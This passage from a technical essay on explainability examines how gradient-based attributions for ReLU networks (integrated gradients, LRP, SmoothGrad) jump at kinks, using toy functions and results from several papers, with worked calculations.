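IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)·∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. With the baseline (0, 0), the averaging does not smooth out the jump. The points on the line from (0, 0) to A are (1.01t, 1.00t), so x₁ is larger than x₂ everywhere after the starting point. The gradient there is (1, 0), and the scores are (1.01, 0), the same as gradient×input. On the line to B, the gradient is always (0, 1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline matches gradient×input in every bias-free ReLU network, because scaling an input by a positive factor never switches a unit on or off.

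With the baseline (0.5, 0), x₁ has a head start. On the line to A, it stays ahead throughout and gets all the credit, so the scores are (0.51, 0). On the line to B, the points are (0.5 + 0.5t, 1.01t), and x₂ draws level at t = 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. The gradient is (1, 0) before that point and (0, 1) after it, which gives

IG₁ = 0.5·0.980 ≈ 0.49

IG₂ = 1.01·0.020 ≈ 0.02

The closer the input is to the tie, the later x₂ reaches x₁ along the path, so the score of x₂ shrinks smoothly to zero. The variation ratio at A and B is about 2.8. The scores change faster when the gap between x₁ and x₂ at the baseline is smaller. For the baseline (0.01, 0), they are (1.00, 0) at A and about (0.50, 0.51) at B, and the ratio is 71.

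But the scores now depend on the baseline. Changing it from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) changes the scores at A from (0.51, 0) to about (0.02, 0.49), although the input and the function stay the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has an output near zero and represents a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. For the maximum of two non-negative numbers, that baseline is (0, 0), which produces the jump.

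Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that between 20 and 300 are usually enough. Each point contributes an ordinary gradient, which jumps when the point crosses a kink, so the computed score has many small jumps. With 50 points and the baseline (0.5, 0), the score of x₂ jumps from 0 to about 0.02 as soon as x₂ overtakes x₁, although the exact integral is continuous there.

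At an exact tie, such as (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the whole line runs along the kink, so the integral is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) warn about this case in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They also consider replacing every ReLU in a network with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. They prove that the integrated gradients of the smooth networks then converge to those of the ReLU network, provided that almost none of the line from the baseline to the input lies on kinks.

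This does not mean that the ReLU network inherits the continuity of the smooth ones. For x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the softplus version has these scores with the baseline (0, 0):

| β | Scores at A | Scores at B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.63, 0.38) | (0.38, 0.63) |
| 1,000 | (0.94, 0.07) | (0.07, 0.94) |
| 10,000 | (1.00, 0.01) | (0.01, 1.00) |

For any given β, the scores change continuously from A to B. The theorem concerns one input at a time as β grows, and the jump returns in the limit. The theorem's condition on the line also guarantees that integrated gradients are continuous at that input. If nearly all of the line lies inside linear regions, a small enough shift of the input leaves nearly all of the gradients along the line unchanged. With the baseline (0, 0), the condition fails exactly where the two numbers are tied.

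The Shapley value also averages over paths, but its paths run parallel to the axes. One goes from (0, 0) to (x₁, 0) and then to (x₁, x₂), and the other changes x₂ first. These paths cross the kink instead of running along it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the two methods on the minimum of two numbers at (1, 3), where integrated gradients give (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). The paper calls preferring either result somewhat subjective. The choice matters more near a tie, because between (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) integrated gradients move all the credit from one number to the other, while the Shapley value stays at (0.5, 0.5).

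Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for each of several sets of axioms, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the whole set. This repairs flawed uniqueness claims in earlier work. None of these axioms requires the scores to be continuous in the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers.

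### One function, different relevance scores

LRP lacks one property that the Shapley value and integrated gradients have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls it implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. The maximum shows what happens without it. Another network for the same function is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

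When x₁ is larger than x₂, the output unit receives x₂ directly and x₁ − x₂ from the ReLU unit. The z⁺ rule assigns all of the ReLU unit's relevance to x₁, so the scores are (x₁ − x₂, x₂). At A they are (0.01, 1.00), so the smaller input, x₂, gets almost all the relevance. Writing the same function as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) changes the scores at A to (1.01, 0).

| Method | Scores at A | Scores at B | Variation ratio |
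|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | (0.51, 0) | (0.49, 0.02) | 2.8 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.41 |
| LRP, Montavon and colleagues' network | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.41 |
| LRP, x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) | (0.01, 1.00) | (0, 1.01) | 1.41 |
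| LRP, x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) | (1.01, 0) | (1.00, 0.01) | 1.41 |

All three LRP explanations are continuous. The last two correspond to the two orders in the Shapley calculation, and their average is the explanation for Montavon and colleagues' network. That network's balanced scores therefore depend on its symmetry. A user who sees only (0.01, 1.00) would conclude that x₂ determined the output, and comparing nearby inputs would give them no reason to doubt it.

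*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* traces the problem to the chain rule. Multiplying the derivatives of a function's successive steps gives the derivative of the whole, however the function is divided into steps. Finite differences and shares do not multiply in this way. The paper also points out that training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and that attributions should not differ for this reason. Such differences are a problem for LRP because Montavon and colleagues say they want to characterise a model's behaviour without explaining its inner workings.

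### Relevance in deep networks

The network for the maximum has only a few units, but in deep networks the z⁺ rule has another weakness. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains it with matrices. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it starts at the second unit, the figures are reversed. After a few more layers the two cases are practically indistinguishable.

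Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. The relevance that reaches the input then has the same pattern whatever relevance starts at the output, and differs only in scale. Saliency maps usually show relative scores, so the difference in scale disappears too. The last layers therefore barely affect the map, even though they determine which class the network predicts.

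To test this, Sixt and colleagues used 200 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each photograph, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. With the z⁺ rule, the structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1, the score for identical maps, while methods without this weakness scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same. Replacing the weights of the later layers with random numbers also left the maps almost unchanged.

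Convergence can occur in a network with only six layers. Sixt and colleagues sent two random relevance vectors down from the top of such a classifier, and by the bottom the median cosine similarity between them exceeded 0.999999. A common variant of LRP, α2β1, also converged, even though it passes negative relevance along negative weights. The signed rule did not converge, which is unsurprising because it amounts to gradient×input. Integrated gradients also avoids this problem because it uses unmodified backpropagation, as do Shapley values, which do not use backpropagation at all.

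One remedy is to use the signed rule in the final, fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers below. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps of VGG-16 then change when the later weights change, but mainly by becoming brighter or darker in whole areas, while the finer detail stays the same. The remedy also introduces discontinuities, because VGG-16 has ReLU units between its fully connected layers, and there the signed rule jumps just as the gradient does.

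In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examine the theory behind the z⁺ rule. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within one linear region, so the root points must lie in the same region as the input. They prove that if the root points stay fixed as the input varies within a region, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point. If the root points can depend on the input, the theory restricts them so little that a suitable choice can justify any explanation.

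Both cases occur in the network for the maximum. With a fixed root point of (0, 0) for every unit, the unit x₁ − x₂ passes on positive and negative amounts, and the result is gradient×input. The z⁺ rule instead gives this unit the root point (x₂, x₂), which moves with the input. Sixt and Landgraf also tested several rules on a small random network with 1,000 random inputs, and every rule placed some root points outside the correct region. They note that the theory allows root points to jump at the border between regions, so it doesn't guarantee continuity. The argument from bounded shares does guarantee continuity and doesn't depend on the theory.

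Defenders of LRP have pointed to its practical success. Arras, Osman and Samek tested it on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the objects relevant to each question are known. They found that maps made with the z⁺ rule highlighted these objects particularly well, and suggested that convergence might matter only in networks with a very large number of layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to an accuracy of 93.47% and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed with the question but looked the same for a wrong answer as for the right one. In this architecture the question enters the network below the final layers, so it can influence the map even if those layers do not.

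Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) offer a more theoretical defence in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They prove that under the z⁺ rule each input's share of the output lies between 0 and 1, whatever the network's weights. The usual bound on the gradient, by contrast, grows with the product of the weights' sizes in all the layers. Bounded scores are useful for averaging the maps of many altered copies of an image. By their formula, 738 copies are enough to bring the average of a given score within 0.05 of its expected value with 95% probability. The guarantee is much weaker for the α2β1 variant, where the bound on the range of the scores in a ten-layer network is 786,432 instead of 1.

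A bounded score can still jump, so this result does not establish continuity. It also does not answer Sixt and colleagues' criticism. Binder and colleagues cite the independence from the weights as the reason LRP maps change so little when someone randomises the later layers, and they count this as robustness. For a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another, it is a defect, because the answer depends on those layers. Sixt and colleagues accept that this defect may matter less in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where explaining local features might be enough.

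The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* also gives evidence that moving towards the signed rule makes explanations worse. It reports tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, using a rule with a parameter γ that is the signed rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. When γ was too low, the prediction fell more slowly as parts of an image were removed in order from highest score to lowest, so the scores were less faithful by this measure.

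### A handwritten digit moved across the image

Montavon and colleagues also compared explanations on a convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They moved an image of a "2" from left to right across the network's input. At each position they recorded the score for the class "2" and computed three explanations: the squared gradient, gradient×input and LRP with the deep Taylor rules. They then added up the relevance in each quadrant of the image to make the results easy to follow.

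The class score varied relatively little as the digit moved. The relevance of each quadrant should change gradually as the digit leaves the left quadrants and enters the right ones. With the squared gradient and gradient×input, this relevance fluctuated strongly from one position to the next. Only LRP produced reasonably continuous curves. Summing the scores within a quadrant lets changes at neighbouring pixels cancel out, so the fluctuations are not just relevance shifting between adjacent pixels.

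The experiment uses one digit and one network, and Montavon and colleagues present the result as curves, without computing a variation ratio. Because the curves compare inputs some distance apart, they can't show whether an explanation jumps or changes steeply but continuously. In large image classifiers, small perturbations can also change LRP maps considerably.

A map that copied the brightness of the image would also produce smooth curves, because the ink moves smoothly from left to right. Montavon and colleagues did run their selectivity test on the same network, blacking out patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and the class score fell fastest with LRP. But as Sixt and colleagues point out, images in this collection contain only one object, so they can't be used to test whether a map would look the same for a different class.

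## A function whose gradient alternates in stripes, and the average of nearby gradients

The maximum of two numbers has a kink only where the numbers are equal, so the gradient at an input far from there stays exact over a wide area. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) construct a function with kinks all over the plane. Every input is close to a kink, so the gradient is reliable only for very small changes to the input. The paper uses this function to argue for averaging the gradients of many nearby inputs.

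### The striped function

For two numbers a and b, let n be the whole-number part of |a − b|. The function is

f(a, b) = max(a, b) − n/2 if n is even

f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd

The lines on which |a − b| is a whole number divide the plane into stripes. The formula for f changes at each edge, but f is continuous there. When a is larger, for example, n is 7 and f = b + 4 if a − b is just below 8, while n is 8 and f = a − 4 if a − b is just above 8. On the edge between them a = b + 8, so both formulas give b + 4. The same calculation works at all the other edges.

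Within a stripe, f depends on only one of the two numbers. If a is larger, the gradient is (1, 0) when n is even and (0, 1) when n is odd. If b is larger, the two gradients swap. The line a = b is also an edge, because f is the maximum there. Each stripe is 1/√2 (about 0.71) wide, so no input is more than about 0.35 from a kink.

Yeh and colleagues compare three inputs:

| Input | n | Output | Gradient |
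|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 11.9) | 8 | 16 | (1, 0) |
| (20, 12.1) | 7 | 16.1 | (0, 1) |
| (20, 15.9) | 4 | 18 | (1, 0) |

As with the maximum, the first two rows have nearly equal inputs and outputs but opposite explanations. The third row shows that the gradients are also poor guides to the effect of a larger change in b. The gradient at (20, 11.9) implies that b is irrelevant, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The output rises by 1 as b goes from 12 to 13 and by 1 again from 14 to 15, but it is flat around both 11.9 and 15.9. Extrapolating from the gradient at (20, 12.1) gives an increase of 3.8 when b rises to 15.9, twice the true increase of 1.9.

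The gradient is still exactly right about tiny changes, as Potyka and colleagues' theorem requires. Rewriting the function shows why that helps so little:

f(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + ½·(distance from a − b to the nearest even number)

The first term is a steady trend with gradient (0.5, 0.5). The second is a ripple that never adds more than 0.5 to the output, but its gradient alternates between (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so it is as steep as the trend. Averaged over many stripes, the ripple's gradients cancel, leaving the trend's (0.5, 0.5). This average correctly predicts the increases of 2 and 1.9.

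### SmoothGrad

The method that computes such averages is called SmoothGrad. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, make n copies of the input x, add random noise to each, and average the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/n)·Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each entry of the noise εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" was motivated by a suspicion that the noise in saliency maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. The paper tests this on images along a straight line from a photograph to a slightly noisier copy that looks the same to a human. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. The paper also allows that scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case the noisy map is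 faithful.

For the striped function, the result depends on how σ compares with the width of the stripes. With σ = 0.05, the expected scores are (0.92, 0.08) at (20, 11.9) and (0.08, 0.92) at (20, 12.1), so the explanation still almost reverses. With σ = 0.5, they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and with σ = 1, they are within 0.0001 of (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. Averaging over a neighbourhood a few stripes wide is enough to make the scores nearly equal, although Yeh and colleagues average over a very large ball.

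### Measuring sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh and colleagues define one measure for each of the gradient's two faults. The max-sensitivity of an explanation R is the largest change in the scores within a distance r of the input:

max ‖R(y) − R(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Unlike the Lipschitz constant, it stays finite at a kink as long as the scores are bounded. At (20, 11.9) with r = 0.1, it is √2 (about 1.41) for the gradient and about 0.03 for SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5.

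Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of changes that the user cares about. If I is a random change, subtracted from the input, the infidelity is the expected value of

(I·R(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

If infidelity is measured only on the change in b from 11.9 to 15.9, the gradient predicts no effect when the true effect is 2, so its infidelity is 4, while the scores (0.5, 0.5) have an infidelity of zero. If b rises only to 11.95, the gradient is exactly right and (0.5, 0.5) is slightly wrong. Infidelity can therefore be calculated only after someone has chosen which changes to count.

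A constant explanation has a max-sensitivity of zero, so Yeh and colleagues look for ways to lower sensitivity without losing fidelity. They prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood. Their theorem about infidelity has more conditions. It bounds the infidelity of the smoothed explanation by the neighbourhood's average infidelity times

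C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

C₁ is small if the model's response to the change I varies little between neighbouring points, relative to the errors of the explanations there. C₂ is at most 1, and is small if those errors have different signs and cancel. The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 1/√2, but the bound makes sense only below 1/4, where the denominator is positive. Smoothing is certain to help only if the whole factor is below 1. For example, if C₁ is 0.04, C₂ must be below 0.6.

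Only experiments can show whether real networks meet these conditions. Yeh and colleagues measured both quantities on 50 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They averaged explanations over 200 noisy copies of each image and scaled all explanations to the same length before measuring sensitivity.

| Images and method | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
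|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient×input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient×input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient×input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Neither measure got worse in any of these cases, but the gains were uneven. Sensitivity did not improve on CIFAR-10, and infidelity hardly improved on ImageNet. As the noise on MNIST increased from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

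An explanation can also have low infidelity but high sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues computed the explanation that minimises infidelity when random squares are removed from the image. On ImageNet, its infidelity was only 0.04, but its max-sensitivity was 1.33, higher than that of unsmoothed gradient×input.

They also tested whether smoothing helps people. Sixteen participants had to judge from saliency maps whether a classifier relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, which is what guessing would achieve. With an explanation optimised for low infidelity on this kind of change, they were right 88% of the time. SmoothGrad lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 in this test without visibly helping the participants, though the sample is small.

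### Smoothing the maximum of two numbers

For the maximum, we can calculate the average exactly. A noisy copy has the gradient (1, 0) if its first number is larger and (0, 1) otherwise, so the first score is the probability that x₁ + ε₁ exceeds x₂ + ε₂. The difference between the two noise terms is normally distributed with standard deviation σ√2. This gives

SG₁ = Φ((x₁ − x₂)/(σ√2))

SG₂ = 1 − SG₁

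where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For A = (1.01, 1.00) and σ = 0.1, the first score is Φ(0.071), or about 0.53.

| σ | Scores at A | Scores at B | Largest variation ratio for any pair of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.497, 0.503) | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 8 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 80 |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 798 |

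The explanation is continuous for every positive σ. At the tie, the first score changes at a rate of 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ, as the gap between the numbers changes. This rate grows as σ shrinks, and the jump returns as σ approaches zero.

The same dependence on σ holds in general. If the gradient of f is never longer than L, the expected SmoothGrad explanation has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/σ, regardless of the number of features. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* proves this for convex functions such as the maximum. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that doesn't require convexity, but it states the constant as L/(2σ), which is too small. For the maximum, L = 1 and the constant is at least 0.56/σ when changes in the input and the explanation are both measured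 as straight-line distances. Restoring a missing factor of 2 in the proof gives L/σ.

These guarantees apply to the average over infinitely many copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement in their maps beyond 50 copies. But with 50 copies and σ = 0.1, the first score at A has a standard error of 0.07, which is more than the difference between A and B. In about three runs out of ten, x₂ would get the higher score at A, although x₁ is larger. Reusing the same noise for every input removes this randomness, but the score then jumps in steps of 1/50, or 0.02.

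Agarwal and colleagues found that averaging gradients over about 200 perturbed copies of an input made explanations stable on data with at most 15 features. Their networks used ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so this experiment doesn't test how well averaging removes jumps.

### The gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad can also be understood without averaging gradients. Define the blurred function

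f_σ(x) = the expected value of f(x + ε)

*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) shows that the gradient of the blurred function is the average of the gradients of f. SmoothGrad with unlimited noisy copies of the input is therefore the exact gradient explanation of a different model, the blurred network, in which the noise rounds off the kinks much as softplus does. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with other methods that explain a smooth surrogate of the network.

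The surrogate's predictions can differ from those of the original function. At A, the maximum is 1.01, but with σ = 0.1 the blurred maximum is about 1.06, because on average noise in either number can only raise the larger of the two. For a convex function the difference can be as large as Lσ√d, where d is the number of features, because the noise adds up over features. In an image with 10,000 features, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the input by a distance of about 10. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) cites evidence that such noisy copies fall outside the distribution of the data, where the network's gradients may have little to do with the original image.

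If we take absolute values before averaging the gradients, the result is generally no longer the gradient of the blurred function. For example, the gradient of |x₁ − x₂| changes sign where x₁ = x₂. The blurred function has a gradient close to (0, 0) there, but the absolute values average to (1, 1).

Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad also gives the slopes of the least-squares linear fit to f over the noisy copies. Together with Yeh and colleagues' formula for the explanation with the lowest infidelity, this means that no other scores have lower infidelity when the changes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. At A with σ = 0.1, the infidelity is about 0.0089 for the gradient and 0.0045 for SmoothGrad. But if the changes have a standard deviation of only 0.001, they almost never reach the tie, so the gradient is practically exact, while the SmoothGrad scores computed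 with σ = 0.1 are not.

### What a choice of σ commits the user to

Choosing σ thus means choosing the size of the changes that the explanation is about. Take a function that a small ReLU network can compute:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 3·c(x₁)

where c leaves numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 unchanged and cuts off anything beyond. At (0, 0), SmoothGrad gives (2.86, 1) with σ = 0.05 and (0.48, 1) with σ = 0.5. Both rankings are right. For small changes x₁ has three times the effect of x₂, but it can never move the output by more than 0.3 from its value at zero, whereas x₂ has no such limit.

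In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove more generally that if a model is not linear, any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless one first specifies the neighbourhood.

People often choose σ by eye. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, because the maps then look sharp and keep the structure of the image, but they say the ideal level differs between images. Choosing by eye encourages users to pick the map that matches their expectations. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) warns against this. In its analysis, taking the gradient amplifies fine-scale variation in the function and adding noise suppresses it, so σ determines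 which scale of pattern dominates the map. The paper proposes choosing σ automatically to extract the most information about the classifier, "whether deemed relevant by a human or not". A standard rule makes maps easier to compare, but it doesn't account for which changes a particular user has in mind. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such choices alongside the map.

Yeh and colleagues mention using the blurred model for predictions as well, by averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad then approximates the gradient of the model that produces the predictions, rather than of a surrogate, but each prediction requires running the network many times.

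## How close inputs lie to a kink in random and trained networks

Yeh and colleagues built the striped function by hand so that every input is close to a kink. A real network's kinks come from its random initial weights and training. How much they disturb its explanations depends on how far a typical input is from the nearest kink and how much the gradient changes there.

### Untrained networks with one input

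*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) used networks whose input is a single number, so the gradient can be plotted against the input as one curve. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units with random, untrained weights, and the input took 256 evenly spaced values from −2 to 2.

With one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = w₁·max(0, x − b₁) + … + w₂₀₀·max(0, x − b₂₀₀)

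and its gradient at x is the sum of the weights of all units whose b is below x. As x increases, the units switch on one after another, and each adds its own random weight to the gradient. The gradient therefore follows a random walk, and with many units it approaches Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of a drifting particle. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.07, so a single kink changes the gradient by about 0.07, while all 200 together change it by about 1. Nearby inputs have similar gradients, even though the gradient changes only in jumps.

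With 24 layers, the curve looked like white noise. Neighbouring inputs were 0.016 apart, but the gradient at one gave almost no information about the gradient at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call this shattering. They were concerned with training, because many training methods assume that gradients at nearby points are similar. But the gradient they plotted for each input is also that input's gradient explanation.

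### Counting shared paths

A path through a network picks one unit from each layer, and it is active when all of its units are on. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the active paths, each of which contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random, these products have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both.

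Suppose each layer has N units, of which half are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both. This is what would happen if coin flips decided which units are on. Over L layers, each input then has (N/2)^L active paths, and the two inputs share (N/4)^L of them. The correlation between their gradients is the shared fraction:

(N/4)^L / (N/2)^L = 1/2^L

This is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

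Balduzzi and colleagues call two inputs typical if a quarter of the units are on for both, and they assume that all pairs are typical. They found that this holds on average in networks with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each unit's input over a batch of data. Without it, the share of units that were on for both inputs rose with depth. By layer 50, each unit was either on for every input or off for every input, so it added no kinks within the range of the data.

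Two nearly identical images are not a typical pair either. If, in each layer, a fraction δ of the units active for one input is inactive for the other, the same counting argument gives a correlation of (1 − δ)^L for L layers. Setting δ = 1/2 gives the theorem's result. With δ = 0.01, the correlation is 0.79 for 24 layers and 0.61 for 50. Small differences between activation patterns therefore matter more in deeper networks, but the theorem does not give the number of units that switch between two similar inputs.

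*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that a wide random network with one input has, on average, about one kink per hidden unit along the whole number line. A network with 24 layers of 200 units would have about 4,800 kinks, or at most 19 on average between neighbouring points of the grid. That is less than one switch per layer, and by the path count, neighbouring gradients would still have a correlation of about 0.9. Balduzzi and colleagues, however, applied mean-centring to the 24-layer network, which keeps its units switching within the range of the data. Much of the white noise in the experiment therefore probably comes from mean-centring.

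Balduzzi and colleagues also connect the rapid increase in jumps with a result that the maximum number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. But for random networks, Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023) prove in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that, under reasonable assumptions, the average density of regions along a line is at most proportional to the product of depth, width and the number of pieces in each activation function. Doubling the depth of a ReLU network therefore doubles this bound instead of squaring it, as exponential growth would.

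### Skip connections

Residual networks (ResNets) have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A path through a skip connection stays active for both inputs. In a random ResNet without batch normalisation, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2, where the first term comes from the skip connection and the second from the ReLU units. It multiplies the covariance between the two inputs' gradients by only 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by (3/2)/2 = 3/4, which leaves about 0.001 after 24 layers. This is far higher than without skip connections, but the decay is still exponential.

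Batch normalisation slows the decay much more. The signal grows as each layer adds to it, so after normalisation the ReLU units of layer l contribute only about 1/l as much as the skip connection. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/√L. Multiplying the ReLU units' contribution by a constant β below 1 slows the decay further, to about 1/(β√L) when L is large. For a residual network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. These figures again concern typical pairs of inputs.

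The proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights. To check convolutional networks, Balduzzi and colleagues took batches of 256 photographs from CIFAR-10 and measured how closely the gradients resembled random vectors. The resemblance increased as depth grew from 2 to 50 layers, and it increased much faster without skip connections. But the photographs in a batch show different things, so this experiment doesn't test how gradients differ between near-duplicates.

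These results are for untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but leave open how it affects training. They found that networks with about 200 layers and no skip connections could train if mirrored pairs of weights made them exactly linear at the start. Kinks appear as soon as training makes the two halves of a pair differ.

### The distance to the nearest kink

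For a trained network, the distance from an input to the nearest border of its linear region has an exact formula. Let z be the number that enters a hidden unit's ReLU. Within the region, z is an affine function of the input, so moving the input by u changes z to z + ∇z·u. The unit switches where this reaches zero. The shortest move that gets there runs parallel to ∇z and has length |z|/‖∇z‖. Lee and colleagues therefore take the smallest value over all hidden units:

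distance = min |z| / ‖∇z‖

Past the first border, the other units' gradients can change, so their formulas may no longer hold. This doesn't affect the minimum, since no unit switches before the first border.

In Montavon and colleagues' network for the maximum, the calculation at A = (1.01, 1.00) is short:

| Unit | \|z\| | ‖∇z‖ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.01 | √2 | 0.007 |
| x₂ − x₁ | 0.01 | √2 | 0.007 |
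| x₁ + x₂ | 2.01 | √2 | 1.42 |
| Output unit | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The smallest value, 0.007, is the distance to the tie.

Max units add more borders than ReLU units. A max unit with n inputs selects the same input only while that input is larger than each of the other n − 1, which adds n − 1 conditions to the region. Lee and colleagues recommend replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which adds no conditions and usually has little effect on performance.

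They calculated the distances for a network with four hidden layers of 300 units, trained on MNIST to an accuracy of 98%. For the 10,000 test digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the median distance was 0.0006. A quarter of the digits were within 0.0003 of a border, and the farthest was 0.0091 away. For comparison, one of the 255 steps from black to white is 0.0039.

The shortest path to a border usually changes many pixels at once. Lee and colleagues also calculated how far the most sensitive pixel of each digit has to change, on its own, to reach a border. The median was 0.0053, or about 1.4 grey levels.

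Random noise can move an image across a border even though it isn't directed at one. If every pixel gets independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, the image's movement toward or away from its nearest border has a standard deviation of 0.0039. A digit at the median distance has about a 44% chance of crossing that border, and any of the network's 1,200 hidden units could switch.

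The 10,000 digits also lay in 10,000 different regions. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by counting: no two digits shared an activation pattern or a set of gradients for the ten class scores. So the toy jump is not rare in this network, because the smallest visible change to a digit will usually cross at least one border. These numbers do not measure how much the gradient changes.

### Training for larger regions

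Lee and colleagues also changed the training to move borders further from the data. The obvious way is to subtract the distance, multiplied by a constant, from the training loss, but the resulting loss is hard to optimise because the distance depends on whichever unit is closest and its formula has ‖∇z‖ in the denominator.

They simplified it by using a freedom in the weights. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes neither the function nor the distance. One can therefore scale the units so that |z| is at least 1 for all the training data. Making ‖∇z‖ small then keeps the borders away. The final penalty averages over the hidden units:

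‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term penalises long gradients, the second applies only to units whose z is close to zero, and the constant C sets the balance between them. The same combination appears in support vector machines, which place a dividing line as far as possible from the data. Lee and colleagues call their version robust local linearity.

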